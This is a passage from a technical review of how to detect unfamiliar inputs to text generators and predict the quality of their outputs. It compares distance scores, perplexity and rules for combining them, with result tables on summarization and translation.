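The order of MD and nearest-neighbor distance reverses for both encoder and decoder states. Hofmann and colleagues appear to take their in-domain output vectors from model-generated summaries, while Ren and colleagues used reference summaries, which may explain part of the drop in output MD. Their results for conversations are close to the earlier ones, with output MD at 0.970 on SAMSum. We can safely conclude that distance reliably detects a change of genre, but how well it detects a change of publisher depends on details of the fit.

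### Translation, and the law set that looks familiar

For the translator, Ren and colleagues found that input vectors generally worked better than output vectors. Sentences vary less between collections than whole documents do, and plain MD struggles:

| Test set | Input MD | Input RMD | Input classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 |
| WMT discussion 2015, test | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
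| OPUS law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 |
| OPUS medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| OPUS Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| OPUS IT | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 |
| OPUS subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| MTNT | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 |

Subtracting the background makes a large difference on nearly every set. On the noisy Reddit comments of MTNT, it raises the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.943.

The law set goes undetected, with a below-chance AUROC of 0.389 for input RMD. This means that legal sentences tend to look more in-domain than held-out sentences from the training collection. Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in vocabulary overlap. In samples of 1,000 sentences, 48.8% of the distinct words in the law set also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out set. When they combined sequences of one to four words, the overlap was 7.7 for law and 8.3 for the held-out set,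 while no other collection exceeded 5.1.

This counts as a failure according to the dataset's label, but it does no harm in selective generation because the translator handles legal text best. A dataset with a different name can still be familiar to the model.

Ren and colleagues also checked how much the choice of background matters by replacing ParaCrawl with sentences from C4. The AUROC of input RMD changed by 0.05 or less on every set except law, where it fell further, to 0.269. This is reassuring, but both backgrounds are large collections of web text, and a narrower one could give quite different results.

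The advantage of distance over perplexity in translation is also less certain than these results suggest. Hofmann and colleagues trained their own translator for 100,000 steps, compared with 2 million for the earlier one. Averaged over eight test sets, output MD had an AUROC of 0.715, perplexity 0.723 and output nearest-neighbor distance 0.744. They attribute perplexity's good performance to the task. A source sentence limits how it can be translated, so low confidence is more likely to signal a real problem than in summarization, where many summaries are acceptable. But this does not explain why perplexity did so much worse with the earlier translator. The law set remained hard to detect, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.65 for MD and nearest-neighbor distance.

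### When one Gaussian does not fit

MD fits one Gaussian to all the reference data, even if the data form separate clusters. Suppose each vector is a single number and the training data form two clusters of equal size, centered at −5 and 5, each with a variance of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A text at the center of either cluster has an MD of 0.96, while a text at 0, in the gap between them, has an MD of 0, the lowest possible. Nearest-neighbor distance with a small k would correctly place that text far from the training data.

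Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that treating hidden states as a single cloud is a serious problem for text generators. With a classifier, the usual remedy is to fit a separate mean for each class, but generated text has no classes. Darrin and colleagues tested the single-cloud assumption and report that it does not hold in text generation. It is less clear how much this harms detection in practice, since RMD detects most of Ren and colleagues' test sets with a single Gaussian per collection. The harm should grow with the variety of the training data. News articles from one publisher plausibly form something like one cloud, but requests for recipes, computer code and translations probably don't.

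RAINPROOF avoids hidden states altogether and scores the probabilities that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary. It has two versions:

- Without reference texts, it measures how far the probabilities at each step are from uniform, which would mean that every token was equally likely. It averages this over the output and uses the result as a measure of normality.
- With reference texts, it averages the probabilities over all steps of an output, giving one average distribution per text. The score is the gap between the new text's distribution and the most similar one in the reference set.

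The second version applies a nearest-neighbor method to probabilities, so it does not require the data to form a single cluster. Neither version requires access to the model's internals, but both require probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the tokens the model chose.

Darrin and colleagues also built a set of tests with subtler shifts than most, such as giving Catalan to a system trained on Spanish, or Afrikaans to one trained on Dutch. They set each detector's cutoff to pass at least 80% of in-domain texts, then measured the quality of what remained. Filtering could lower the average quality, because detectors could discard inputs that the model translated well and keep ones it translated badly. They report that RAINPROOF's scores matched output quality more closely than traditional detectors' scores did.

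### What averaging over tokens hides

As described so far, both MD and nearest-neighbor distance start from an average over tokens. Hofmann and colleagues give a simple example in which averaging hides the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No unfamiliar token lies near a familiar one, but every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can tell the two groups apart.

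Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several weighted averages. Each uses a learned vector to determine which tokens count most, so a few unusual tokens can dominate the result instead of being averaged out. The score becomes ordinary MD when the weighting is turned off and the number of averages equals the dimension of the hidden state. The researchers train only on in-domain text but use some web text to choose the settings.

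AP-OOD's gains are large where MD was weakest. On input vectors for CNN and Daily Mail articles, it raises the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.975. With a cutoff that accepts 95% of BBC articles, MD accepts 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD accepts 13%. The improvement in translation is smaller, with the average AUROC on input vectors rising from 0.710 to 0.748. These experiments test detection and don't measure how well the score predicts quality. Another way to keep the detail is to compute a separate distance for each token.

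RMD can show which part of a text is unfamiliar, even with plain averages. Ren and colleagues remove one sentence at a time and record how much the score changes. In an article that contained tweets with emojis, removing the tweets lowered the score and removing the main text raised it. A system could use this method to clean up an input before deciding whether to abstain.

### Other summarizers, translators and question answerers

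Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested plain MD on three more encoder-decoder models: mBART for translation, BART for summarization and a small T5 for question answering. For translation, they compared MD on encoder states with a length-normalized likelihood score, which ranks outputs in the same order as perplexity. The table gives AUROCs for two translation models, both trained on English input.

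| Unfamiliar input | Into German: MD | Into German: likelihood | Into Russian: MD | Into Russian: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled words | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| French sentences | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Speech transcripts | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Reddit comments | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The German translation model often copied French sentences unchanged and assigned the copies a high probability. Likelihood therefore rated these useless outputs as safer than real translations, but distance in the encoder states detected the French inputs.

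The Russian translator shows the reverse, with likelihood beating MD on three of the four kinds of input, narrowly on Reddit comments and clearly on the other two. Two translators built on the same pretrained model can therefore differ in which signal works better. A model that has learned to write in another alphabet may be less prone to copying, so its confidence may drop as it should.

In summarization, Mahalanobis distance (MD) on encoder states had an AUROC of 0.95 or more in fifteen of sixteen pairings of training data and unfamiliar input. Its advantage over likelihood was largest for a summarizer trained on movie reviews. Likelihood scored between 0.20 and 0.34 on emails, debates and BBC news, far worse than chance, while MD separated all three perfectly. In question answering, the AUROC of MD on encoder states ranged from 0.87 to 1.00.

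Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried robust density estimation, a variant that compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions and limits the influence of outliers on the covariance. It was less dependable than plain MD. It separated speech transcripts perfectly for the Russian translator, but for a summarizer trained on BBC news it scored only 0.58 on movie reviews, while MD scored 0.87.

Encoder states beat decoder states in all the translation and question-answering experiments, and usually matched or beat them in summarization. Ren and colleagues instead found that output MD was much better for news summaries, so testing is needed to find which states work better. The choice of layer and averaging method also mattered, and averaging the last layer gave the most stable results. Taking each coordinate's maximum across tokens, instead of its mean, cut the AUROC for speech transcripts with the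 Russian translator from 0.86 to 0.63.

A person would immediately recognize most of these inputs, such as shuffled words or Russian questions, as the wrong kind of input, and translation quality drops sharply on several of them. The high AUROCs show that MD detects such inputs well, but they are weaker evidence that it can identify bad summaries of ordinary articles.

### Decoder-only models

Ren and colleagues expected their method to carry over to decoder-only models but did not test it on them. These models have no separate encoder, so the input vector has to come from the prompt's tokens and the output vector from the generated ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares several scores, including MD and RMD, which it computes from decoder states averaged over the generated tokens. It fits a separate reference Gaussian to each task's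 training examples and fits the background for RMD to a broad general-purpose collection. It classes both scores as measures of how familiar a text is, not of how confident the model is in its response.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that sorts users' prompts to a language model into safe and unsafe, and uses distance to detect kinds of prompt it has not seen before. The filter averages a prompt's token vectors from the second-to-last layer and computes the distance from that average to two means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones. If even the smaller distance exceeds a cutoff, the filter flags the prompt as unfamiliar. Because it has labels for the two classes, it doesn't have to assume that all familiar prompts form a single cloud, but most text generators lack such labels.

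Hofmann and colleagues report that AP-OOD also works on Pythia-160M, a decoder-only model with 160 million parameters. That is tiny by current standards, and they name several obstacles to applying the method to larger models. Developers often keep the training data secret, so outsiders cannot draw a reference sample from it. The data are also so broad that it is hard to find text that is certainly out-of-domain. A model trained in several phases also has no single dataset that defines what is in-domain.

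Fitting the reference to one task's examples avoids the first and third of these obstacles, but it changes what the distance means. For the BBC summarizer, a large distance meant that a text was unlike the model's fine-tuning data. For a general-purpose model with a reference set of medical questions, it means only that a text is unlike those questions. The model may have been trained on millions of texts like it and handle them well.

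## Rules for combining the two scores

A system that abstains needs a single ranking of its outputs to decide which to reject first. Perplexity and distance often rank outputs differently, so the designer has to choose a rule for combining them. All the rules start from scores that rise with risk, such as perplexity, 1 − P(y | x) and distance.

### Why adding the raw scores fails

The scales of distance and perplexity are too different for the raw values to be added. If BBC articles followed the fitted Gaussian exactly, the MD of their 1,024-number input vectors would average 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A rise in perplexity from 2 to 4 is a serious loss of confidence, but it would add only 2 to the sum, while ordinary variation in distance would change the sum by about 45. The sum would therefore rank outputs almost exactly as distance alone does. Ren and colleagues give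 the different ranges as their reason for not adding raw values.

Rescaling has limited benefit because distances can have long tails. MD is a squared distance, so a text two standard deviations from the mean in one direction adds 4, while a text twenty standard deviations away adds 400. Suppose five outputs have distances of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020, 1,030 and 5,000. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.51, −0.50, −0.50, −0.49 and 2.00. Because of the one extreme text, the other four differ by at most 0.02, so their order would depend almost entirely on perplexity.

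Percentile ranks turn the same five distances into 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. This keeps the ordinary outputs distinguishable but hides how extreme the last one is.

### Adding percentile ranks

The percentile-rank sum is the simpler of the two rules that Ren and colleagues propose. The percentile rank of a score x is

PR(x) = R(x) / N × 100

where R(x) is the position of x in a list of N scores sorted from lowest to highest. The rule has three steps:

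1. Store the perplexities and distances of N reference outputs.
2. Find the percentile rank of the new output's perplexity among the stored perplexities, and of its distance among the stored distances.
3. Add the two ranks, and reject the outputs with the highest sums first.

Combining the scores by rank requires no graded outputs or training. In an experiment, the test outputs can serve as the list for ranking. A live system that handles one request at a time needs a stored list, and the ranks depend on what that list contains.

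The rule's weakness is that its weights are fixed. Perplexity and distance each count for half of the total, even on inputs where one of them is useless. Adding more scores unintentionally changes the balance. When Ren and colleagues added the ranks of perplexity, input RMD and output RMD, distance made up two thirds of the total. Across all the translation sets combined, tau with BLEURT was 0.311, compared with 0.361 for perplexity and input RMD alone.

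### Predicting quality with a regression

Ren and colleagues' other rule learns the weights from graded outputs. It predicts quality with a linear regression:

predicted quality = b₀ + b₁ × perplexity + b₂ × input RMD + b₃ × output RMD

1. Collect outputs with their perplexities, distances and a quality score such as ROUGE or BLEURT.
2. Choose the coefficients b₀ to b₃ that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible.
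3. Predict the quality of each new output, and reject the lowest predictions first.

The coefficients put the two scores in the same units, so the scores don't need to be converted to ranks first. If one score is uninformative in the graded sample, its coefficient will be close to zero. The combined score is on the scale of the quality measure, so an operator can set a cutoff such as a predicted BLEURT of 0.6.

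The main drawback of the regression is that it needs a graded sample resembling the outputs that the system will later judge. Ren and colleagues fitted the regression on a random 10% of their data and tested it on the rest. The random split presumably gave the regression examples from every collection in the test, including the unfamiliar ones. A news service that starts receiving articles from a new publisher has no graded examples from that publisher.

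The regression also learns any faults of the quality measure. For summarization, Ren and colleagues trained it on ROUGE-1, which penalizes summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles for being shorter than their references. Since those articles also have higher distances, the regression could learn to penalize distance more than human readers would. The harm seems to have been small, because the regression's predictions agreed with human ratings about as well as the rank sum did. Long tails are also a problem here, because a few extreme distances can strongly influence the coefficients, and the rule can predict a quality below zero for texts with such distances.

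### Likelihood as one feature among many

Vazhentsev and colleagues, in their work on Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, use a larger regression. It takes a distance from every layer of the model and treats likelihood as one more feature:

1. Split a set of graded responses into two parts.
2. Use one part to fit the reference means and covariances for each layer.
3. Compute a distance at every layer for each response in the other part.
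4. Compress these distances to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with a few that keep most of their variation.
5. Append P(y | x) as an eleventh feature, and fit a linear regression that predicts the negative of the quality score.
6. Refit the means and covariances on all the graded responses.

Compressing the layer distances matters because they can be highly correlated, and a regression on many correlated features tends to overfit. This rule needs more data than the regression on three scores because both the reference distributions and the coefficients must be estimated from the same graded responses. Vazhentsev and colleagues used between 408 and 5,000 training texts per dataset.

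A linear combination that uses P(y | x) without taking its logarithm treats nearly all long outputs as equal. If each token of a 50-token summary has a probability of 0.7, P is about 0.00000002, and making the summary a thousand times more probable would barely change the prediction. The P of a one-word answer can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the feature can still separate good short answers from bad ones. If the training data mix short answers with summaries, the feature's coefficient may also partly reflect the difference between those tasks. The average log-likelihood would vary much more among long outputs, though it is a different score with its own errors.

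### Hybrid uncertainty quantification

Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) uses different formulas depending on how familiar the input is. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for text classifiers, and the work on Llama and Gemma applies it to generated text. HUQ takes a likelihood score, a distance score, the same two scores for a set of reference outputs, and three settings: a distance threshold, a likelihood threshold and a weight α between 0 and 1.

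| Distance score | Likelihood score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| At or below its threshold | At or below its threshold | Likelihood rank among the familiar reference outputs only |
| At or below its threshold | Above its threshold | Likelihood rank among all reference outputs |
| Above its threshold | Any | (1 − α) × distance rank + α × likelihood rank, both among all reference outputs |

These are plain ranks, so with 100 reference outputs they run up to 100. In the top row, the reference set contains only outputs whose distances are below the threshold. This smaller set keeps the ranks low, which suits the outputs that Vazhentsev and colleagues consider the most trustworthy. The middle row covers familiar inputs with improbable outputs, which they consider the most error-prone, so the rule uses the full range of ranks.

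For unfamiliar inputs, the rule mixes the two scores, because a model can generalize beyond its training data and so its probabilities may still be informative. A smaller α puts more weight on distance.

Choosing HUQ's settings requires graded outputs. For the classifiers, Vazhentsev and colleagues tried eleven values of α, five distance thresholds and three likelihood thresholds, or 165 combinations, on a fifth of the training data. If α is 0.5 and the distance threshold is so low that no output counts as familiar, HUQ ranks outputs in the same order as the percentile-rank sum. A search that includes those settings therefore can't do worse than the rank sum on the tuning data, although it can on new data.

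The thresholds can make the combined score jump. For example, if α is 0.5, the distance threshold is at rank 50 and the likelihood threshold is at rank 80, an output with a likelihood rank of 90 and a distance rank of 40 has a combined score of 90. If its distance rank is 60 instead, the score drops to 75, the average of 60 and 90. The less familiar output therefore looks safer, and the score doesn't return to 90 until the distance rank also reaches 90.

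HUQ may also help least when the test data differ greatly from the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained an extra classifier to tell training texts from test texts, and measured its success by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. On Amazon reviews the F1 was 0.75, and one version of HUQ improved on the better of its two component scores by only 0.3%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements for testing hate-speech detectors, the F1 was 0 and the improvement was 11%. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the pattern to errors on unfamiliar inputs, which distance alone already detects well. This evidence comes from eight classification datasets, so it only suggests that the same may be true of text generators.

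### Four outputs in two orders

This example uses four outputs and 100 reference outputs, so ranks and percentiles are the same numbers. HUQ's illustrative settings are a distance threshold at the 50th percentile, a likelihood threshold at the 80th and an α of 0.5. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried distance thresholds for classifiers only up to 0.2, which presumably means the 20th percentile.

| Output | Perplexity percentile | Distance percentile | Rank sum | HUQ score |
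|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 30 | At most 20 |
| B | 90 | 15 | 105 | 90 |
| C | 15 | 95 | 110 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |

A and B are familiar. HUQ ranks A's perplexity among the 50 familiar reference outputs, at most 20 of which can rank at or below it. B keeps its full rank of 90 because it is above the likelihood threshold. C and D are unfamiliar, so each gets the average of its two percentiles.

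The rank sum rejects D first, then C, B and A. HUQ rejects B first, then the other three in the same order.

Rejecting D first makes sense if perplexity and distance are two noisy measures of the same quality. Two moderately bad scores are then stronger evidence of a poor output than one very bad score and one good one. HUQ's order assumes that high perplexity is most informative on familiar inputs. B resembles text the model handles routinely, so its high perplexity probably means something is wrong. C is unfamiliar, but its perplexity is low, and HUQ counts that in its favor.

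Whether C deserves the credit depends on the model. The German translation model that copied French sentences unchanged gave those useless copies high probabilities, so they would look like C. A model that translated an unfamiliar document well could produce the same two percentiles.

The settings affect the ranking as much as the choice of rule does. With the likelihood threshold at the 95th percentile instead of the 80th, HUQ would rank B among familiar outputs only, and B's score could not exceed 50. The order would then be D, C, B, A, the same as for the rank sum. With the original thresholds and an α of 0.2, C would score 79 and overtake D.

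### Whether a good score should offset a bad one

An additive rule lets a good score on one signal make up for a bad score on the other. If a system rejected every output with a rank sum above 115, it would reject D and show C, although C is at the 95th percentile of distance. An output at the 100th percentile of perplexity and the lowest percentile of distance would get about the same sum as one at the 50th percentile of both. Linear regression also lets one signal offset the other, but it uses raw distance, which has no upper limit, so an extreme distance is harder to offset.

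Adding the two scores is a poor fit if each score indicates a separate fault and either fault is enough to ruin an output. Suppose one output's likelihood implies a 90% chance of one fault, and its hidden-state distance implies a 5% chance of the other. If the faults occur independently, the chance that the output has at least one is 1 − 0.10 × 0.95, or about 90%. For a second output with a 50% chance of each fault, it is 75%. Adding the probabilities would wrongly rank the second output as more likely to be bad, with a total of 1.00 against 0.95. Using the larger of the two probabilities ranks the outputs correctly.

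A maximum rule scores an output by the worse of its two percentiles, so the four outputs get 20, 90, 95 and 60, which ranks them C, B, D, A from worst to best. A good score on one signal can't offset a bad score on the other. But the rule ignores agreement between the signals, since an output at (60, 60) gets the same score as one at (60, 5). It also accumulates false alarms from both signals. If the percentiles are independent, rejecting everything above the 90th percentile on either signal rejects 19% of outputs.

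A two-stage gate rejects every output beyond a distance threshold, then ranks the rest by perplexity. With the threshold at the 50th percentile, the four outputs go in the order C, D, B, A. This protects users from confident nonsense on unusual inputs, but it also discards every good output on those inputs. The loss could be large for the BBC summarizer, whose summaries of articles from other publishers were often usable.

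HUQ lies between an additive rule and a gate, because it adds the signals only for unfamiliar inputs. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on text from Llama 3.1 8B, including a setting where they trained each rule on some datasets and tested it on another. HUQ had the best average rank among eight methods, 1.71, ahead of sequence probability alone at 2.29 and the larger regression at 3.00. These figures don't isolate the effect of gating, because HUQ's distance score was itself the output of a trained regression. Ren and colleagues report only rank sums and linear regressions, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a maximum or a hard gate would have worked better.

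### Do the scores measure two kinds of uncertainty?

The usual argument for combining the scores is that perplexity measures aleatoric uncertainty and distance measures epistemic uncertainty. Ren and colleagues took this interpretation from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), who worked mostly on image classifiers. Mukhoti and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities and epistemic uncertainty by the density of the hidden vector. They calculate the two separately because the training objective that gives the best estimate of one does not give the best estimate of the other. According to the paper that introduced HUQ, Mukhoti and colleagues' method relies on density alone for unfamiliar inputs, which makes it a harder gate than HUQ.

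A classifier's probabilities are not enough on their own to judge unfamiliar inputs. One experiment took 30 networks trained on the same small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on pictures of house numbers. The entropy of their predictions varied considerably from network to network, so a single network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance differences in training.

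Researchers have more recently questioned whether uncertainty divides into these two kinds. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) find that common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose a learner knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum, because they predict opposite results. If it means the number of possibilities remaining, it is close to its minimum. If it means distance from the training data, as it does in the argument for combining perplexity with hidden-state distance, it depends on how much nearby data the learner saw.

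The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how one models the problem. The uncertainty in a coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two categories can cover.

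*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the usual two categories of uncertainty don't cover every case. It constructs an uncertainty that is not aleatoric and that no amount of data from the model's normal setting can reduce, but that a single observation from another source removes. As a rough analogy, if every article calls a politician only "the minister", reading more such articles won't reveal the name, but a government directory will.

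Kirchhof and colleagues review the experiments that most directly challenge the use of combined scores. Across a wide range of methods, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, and the aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. If perplexity and distance were that similar, combining them would add almost nothing.

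But most of that evidence concerns methods that split one total into two parts. Perplexity and distance are calculated separately and can disagree sharply. Perplexity was worse than chance at telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, while output RMD separated them well, which could not happen if the two scores ranked the articles almost identically. Perplexity also doesn't fit neatly into the aleatoric category, since it detected Reddit stories and chats fairly well.

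### Different errors are enough

Combining the scores can help if one is often right about outputs that the other misjudges, even if both measure the same kind of uncertainty. In Ren and colleagues' comparison with human ratings, tau was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for output RMD on BBC articles, but 0.068 for perplexity and 0.314 for output RMD on chat transcripts. These figures are rough because each set had only 100 summaries, but the two scores do seem to be useful on different kinds of text.

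Different errors can still fail to help if one score is much worse than the other. Let r₁ be the correlation between perplexity rank and poor quality, r₂ the same for distance rank, and ρ the correlation between the two ranks. The correlation between their sum and poor quality is

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

When r₁ is positive, the sum beats perplexity alone only if

r₂ / r₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

If the two ranks are uncorrelated, adding distance with equal weight is worthwhile only if distance is at least 41% as informative as perplexity. If their correlation is 0.5, distance must be at least 73% as informative. These thresholds are based on ordinary correlation, so they are only a guide to the effect on tau.

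Combining distance with perplexity can work worse than using perplexity alone when distance ranks outputs poorly. Within Ren and colleagues' Koran and IT translation sets, input RMD ranked translations slightly worse than chance. Adding its percentile rank to that of perplexity cut tau from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran set and from 0.225 to 0.154 on the IT set. A regression could in principle avoid this by giving distance almost no weight, but Ren and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients for all domains. Their regression also did worse than perplexity alone, with a tau of 0.180 on the Koran set and 0.119 on the IT set.

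## Results on summarization and translation

Ren and colleagues provide the main evidence for combining perplexity with distance. They scored the outputs of their BBC summarizer and English-to-French translator with each signal alone and with both together, then measured how well each score predicted quality.

To measure the quality of the summarizer's output, Ren and colleagues drew 100 random test examples from each of XSum, CNN/DailyMail, Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, and had three crowdworkers rate each of the 400 summaries. The workers lived in the US, had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%, and earned $0.80 per rating. Summaries of Reddit TIFU stories received an average rating of 0.45, between the averages for news articles and chats.

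The raters often disagreed. The three ratings of a summary had a typical standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18, just under one mark on the five-point scale, which is worth 0.2. No score could predict such noisy ratings perfectly, so a tau well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a score is poor.

For the translator, BLEURT stands in for human raters.

### Results with all collections pooled

These results are for all 400 summaries combined. The entailment model is the separate network that checks whether the article supports the summary. The rank sum adds the percentile ranks of perplexity and output RMD. The last column is the area under the quality-abstention curve.

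| Score for summaries | Tau with human ratings | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.300 | 0.458 |
| Input RMD | 0.336 | 0.466 |
| Entailment model | 0.381 | 0.469 |
| Output RMD | 0.385 | 0.474 |
| Rank sum | 0.415 | 0.478 |
| Regression | 0.422 | 0.481 |

Both combined scores beat every individual score, including the entailment model's, which takes much more compute. Most of the improvement over perplexity comes from using distance. Output RMD alone has a tau 0.085 higher than perplexity's, and combining the two in the rank sum increases that gain to 0.115.

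The translation results more strongly support using both scores. The rank sum in this table combines perplexity with input RMD. COMET and Prism are the external quality estimators, used here without a reference translation.

| Score for translations | Tau with BLEURT | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.195 | 0.623 |
| Perplexity | 0.286 | 0.627 |
| Prism | 0.301 | 0.638 |
| COMET | 0.336 | 0.644 |
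| Regression | 0.352 | 0.645 |
| Rank sum | 0.361 | 0.647 |

Input RMD is clearly worse than perplexity here, but adding it to perplexity raises tau from 0.286 to 0.361. On its own, the distance keeps better translations than perplexity only at abstention rates above 65%. Few operators would withhold two out of three translations, so the distance is not a practical replacement for perplexity.

The areas under the curves rank the scores in the same order as tau, but their size is hard to interpret. The 400 human ratings average 0.54, so rejecting summaries at random would give an area of 0.54 if the curve covered every abstention rate from 0 to 100%. Every score in the summarization table has a smaller area, even though all of them rank summaries better than chance, so the curves probably stop well short of 100%.

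The results depend somewhat on the quality measure. When Ren and colleagues measured summaries by ROUGE-1, perplexity and output RMD tied with an area of 0.221, and the rank sum reached 0.228. The entailment model fell to 0.207, tied for the lowest of all the scores. A summary can be faithful to the article and still share few words with the reference, so entailment is a weak predictor of ROUGE.

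The choice of distance matters too. The logistic classifier was the best detector of unfamiliar news, but it combines poorly with perplexity. Adding the ranks of its output score and perplexity gives a pooled tau of only 0.330 for summaries, compared with 0.415 when output RMD is used instead. Subtracting a background distance makes almost no difference to the pooled result in summarization, where output MD has a tau of 0.384 and output RMD 0.385. In translation the subtraction is essential, because plain input MD has a tau of 0.007.

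### Which outputs the combined score rejects first

Ren and colleagues also counted how many outputs from each collection remained as they raised the abstention rate. Using the rank sum, the summarization system rejects summaries of Reddit stories and chats first. It rejects almost none of the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until it has rejected more than 30% of all outputs, and it keeps the BBC summaries longest. The translation system first rejects translations of the Koran, the noisy Reddit comments in MTNT and the subtitles. It rejects translations of the law set and of held-out sentences similar to the training data last.

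This order roughly follows the average quality of each collection, as a user would want. But it also means that much of the benefit doesn't depend on judging individual outputs. Rejecting every Reddit and SAMSum summary would raise the average rating from 0.54 to 0.66, and an operator who knows where each text comes from could do that without a distance score.

### Gains between collections and within them

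A pooled tau mixes two abilities: ranking chat summaries below BBC summaries, and ranking one BBC summary below another. If the collections are equally large, the pooled value is a weighted average:

pooled tau = s × (average tau within collections) + (1 − s) × (tau across collections)

Here s is the share of pairs in which both outputs come from the same collection. The 400 summaries form 79,800 pairs, of which 60,000 contain summaries from different collections, so s is about 0.25. For ten translation sets of 1,000 sentences each, s is 0.10. The pooled results therefore depend mostly on how well a score separates the collections.

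The results within each summarization collection show where the extra accuracy comes from:

| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.148 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.190 |
| Rank sum | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.264 |
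| Entailment model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.251 |

On BBC articles, the rank sum is no better than perplexity alone, so this experiment gives no reason to add a distance score to a summarizer that only receives familiar articles.

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the rank sum reaches a tau of 0.350, nearly double perplexity's 0.186 and well above output RMD's. Adding two scores helps this much only if they often disagree. The copyright notice from the Kansas City story is plausibly one source of disagreement, because the summarizer may write this stock sentence with high confidence even though it looks nothing like a BBC summary. The notices for that story and for the potato crisp had two of the three highest rank sums among the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

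On Reddit stories and chats, output RMD alone does better than the rank sum. Perplexity is nearly useless within those collections, so giving it half the weight dilutes the distance score. The rank sum beats both of its parts only on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where each part has some value.

Averaged over the four collections, the rank sum improves on perplexity by 0.10. Since a quarter of all pairs come from within a collection, this accounts for about 0.026 of the pooled gain of 0.115. The remaining 0.089, or nearly four fifths, comes from ranking outputs of different collections. (Many summaries have the same median rating, and these ties make the split approximate.)

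Adding the rank of input RMD to the rank of perplexity lowers the average tau within collections from 0.148 to 0.128, but raises the pooled tau from 0.300 to 0.358. The drop within collections makes sense, because input RMD depends only on the article, while output RMD partly measures the quality of the summary.

In translation, the distance score does almost nothing within collections:

| Test set | Input RMD | Rank sum | Change from perplexity alone | COMET |
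|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT15 held-out (in-domain) | 0.147 | 0.321 | +0.012 | 0.184 |
| WMT news 2014 | 0.091 | 0.361 | +0.024 | 0.397 |
| WMT discussion 2015, development | 0.049 | 0.351 | −0.001 | 0.402 |
| WMT discussion 2015, test | 0.115 | 0.410 | +0.035 | 0.443 |
| OPUS law | 0.197 | 0.382 | −0.007 | 0.324 |
| OPUS medical | 0.013 | 0.230 | +0.006 | 0.253 |
| OPUS Koran | −0.071 | 0.161 | −0.061 | 0.359 |
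| OPUS IT | −0.060 | 0.154 | −0.071 | 0.174 |
| OPUS subtitles | 0.098 | 0.261 | +0.034 | 0.297 |
| MTNT | 0.083 | 0.354 | +0.013 | 0.414 |

Adding distance leaves the average within-set tau at 0.30, because small gains on some sets offset losses on the Koran and IT sets. The entire pooled gain of 0.075 therefore comes from comparing translations from different sets. Subtitles and IT text had lower perplexity than training-style sentences and so looked safer, although the translator handled them worse. Adding distance corrects this error.

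The rank sum has a higher tau than COMET when the translation sets are pooled, 0.361 to 0.336, but COMET ranks translations better within eight of the ten sets, often by a clear margin. COMET's average tau within a set is 0.32. Someone translating only subtitles would do better with COMET, if they have the compute to run a second network. The entailment model's average within the four summarization collections equals the rank sum's, but the entailment model does better on BBC articles and worse on chats.

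The distance term mostly separates familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones. The main exception is output distance in summarization, which also helps find bad summaries within the unfamiliar collections.

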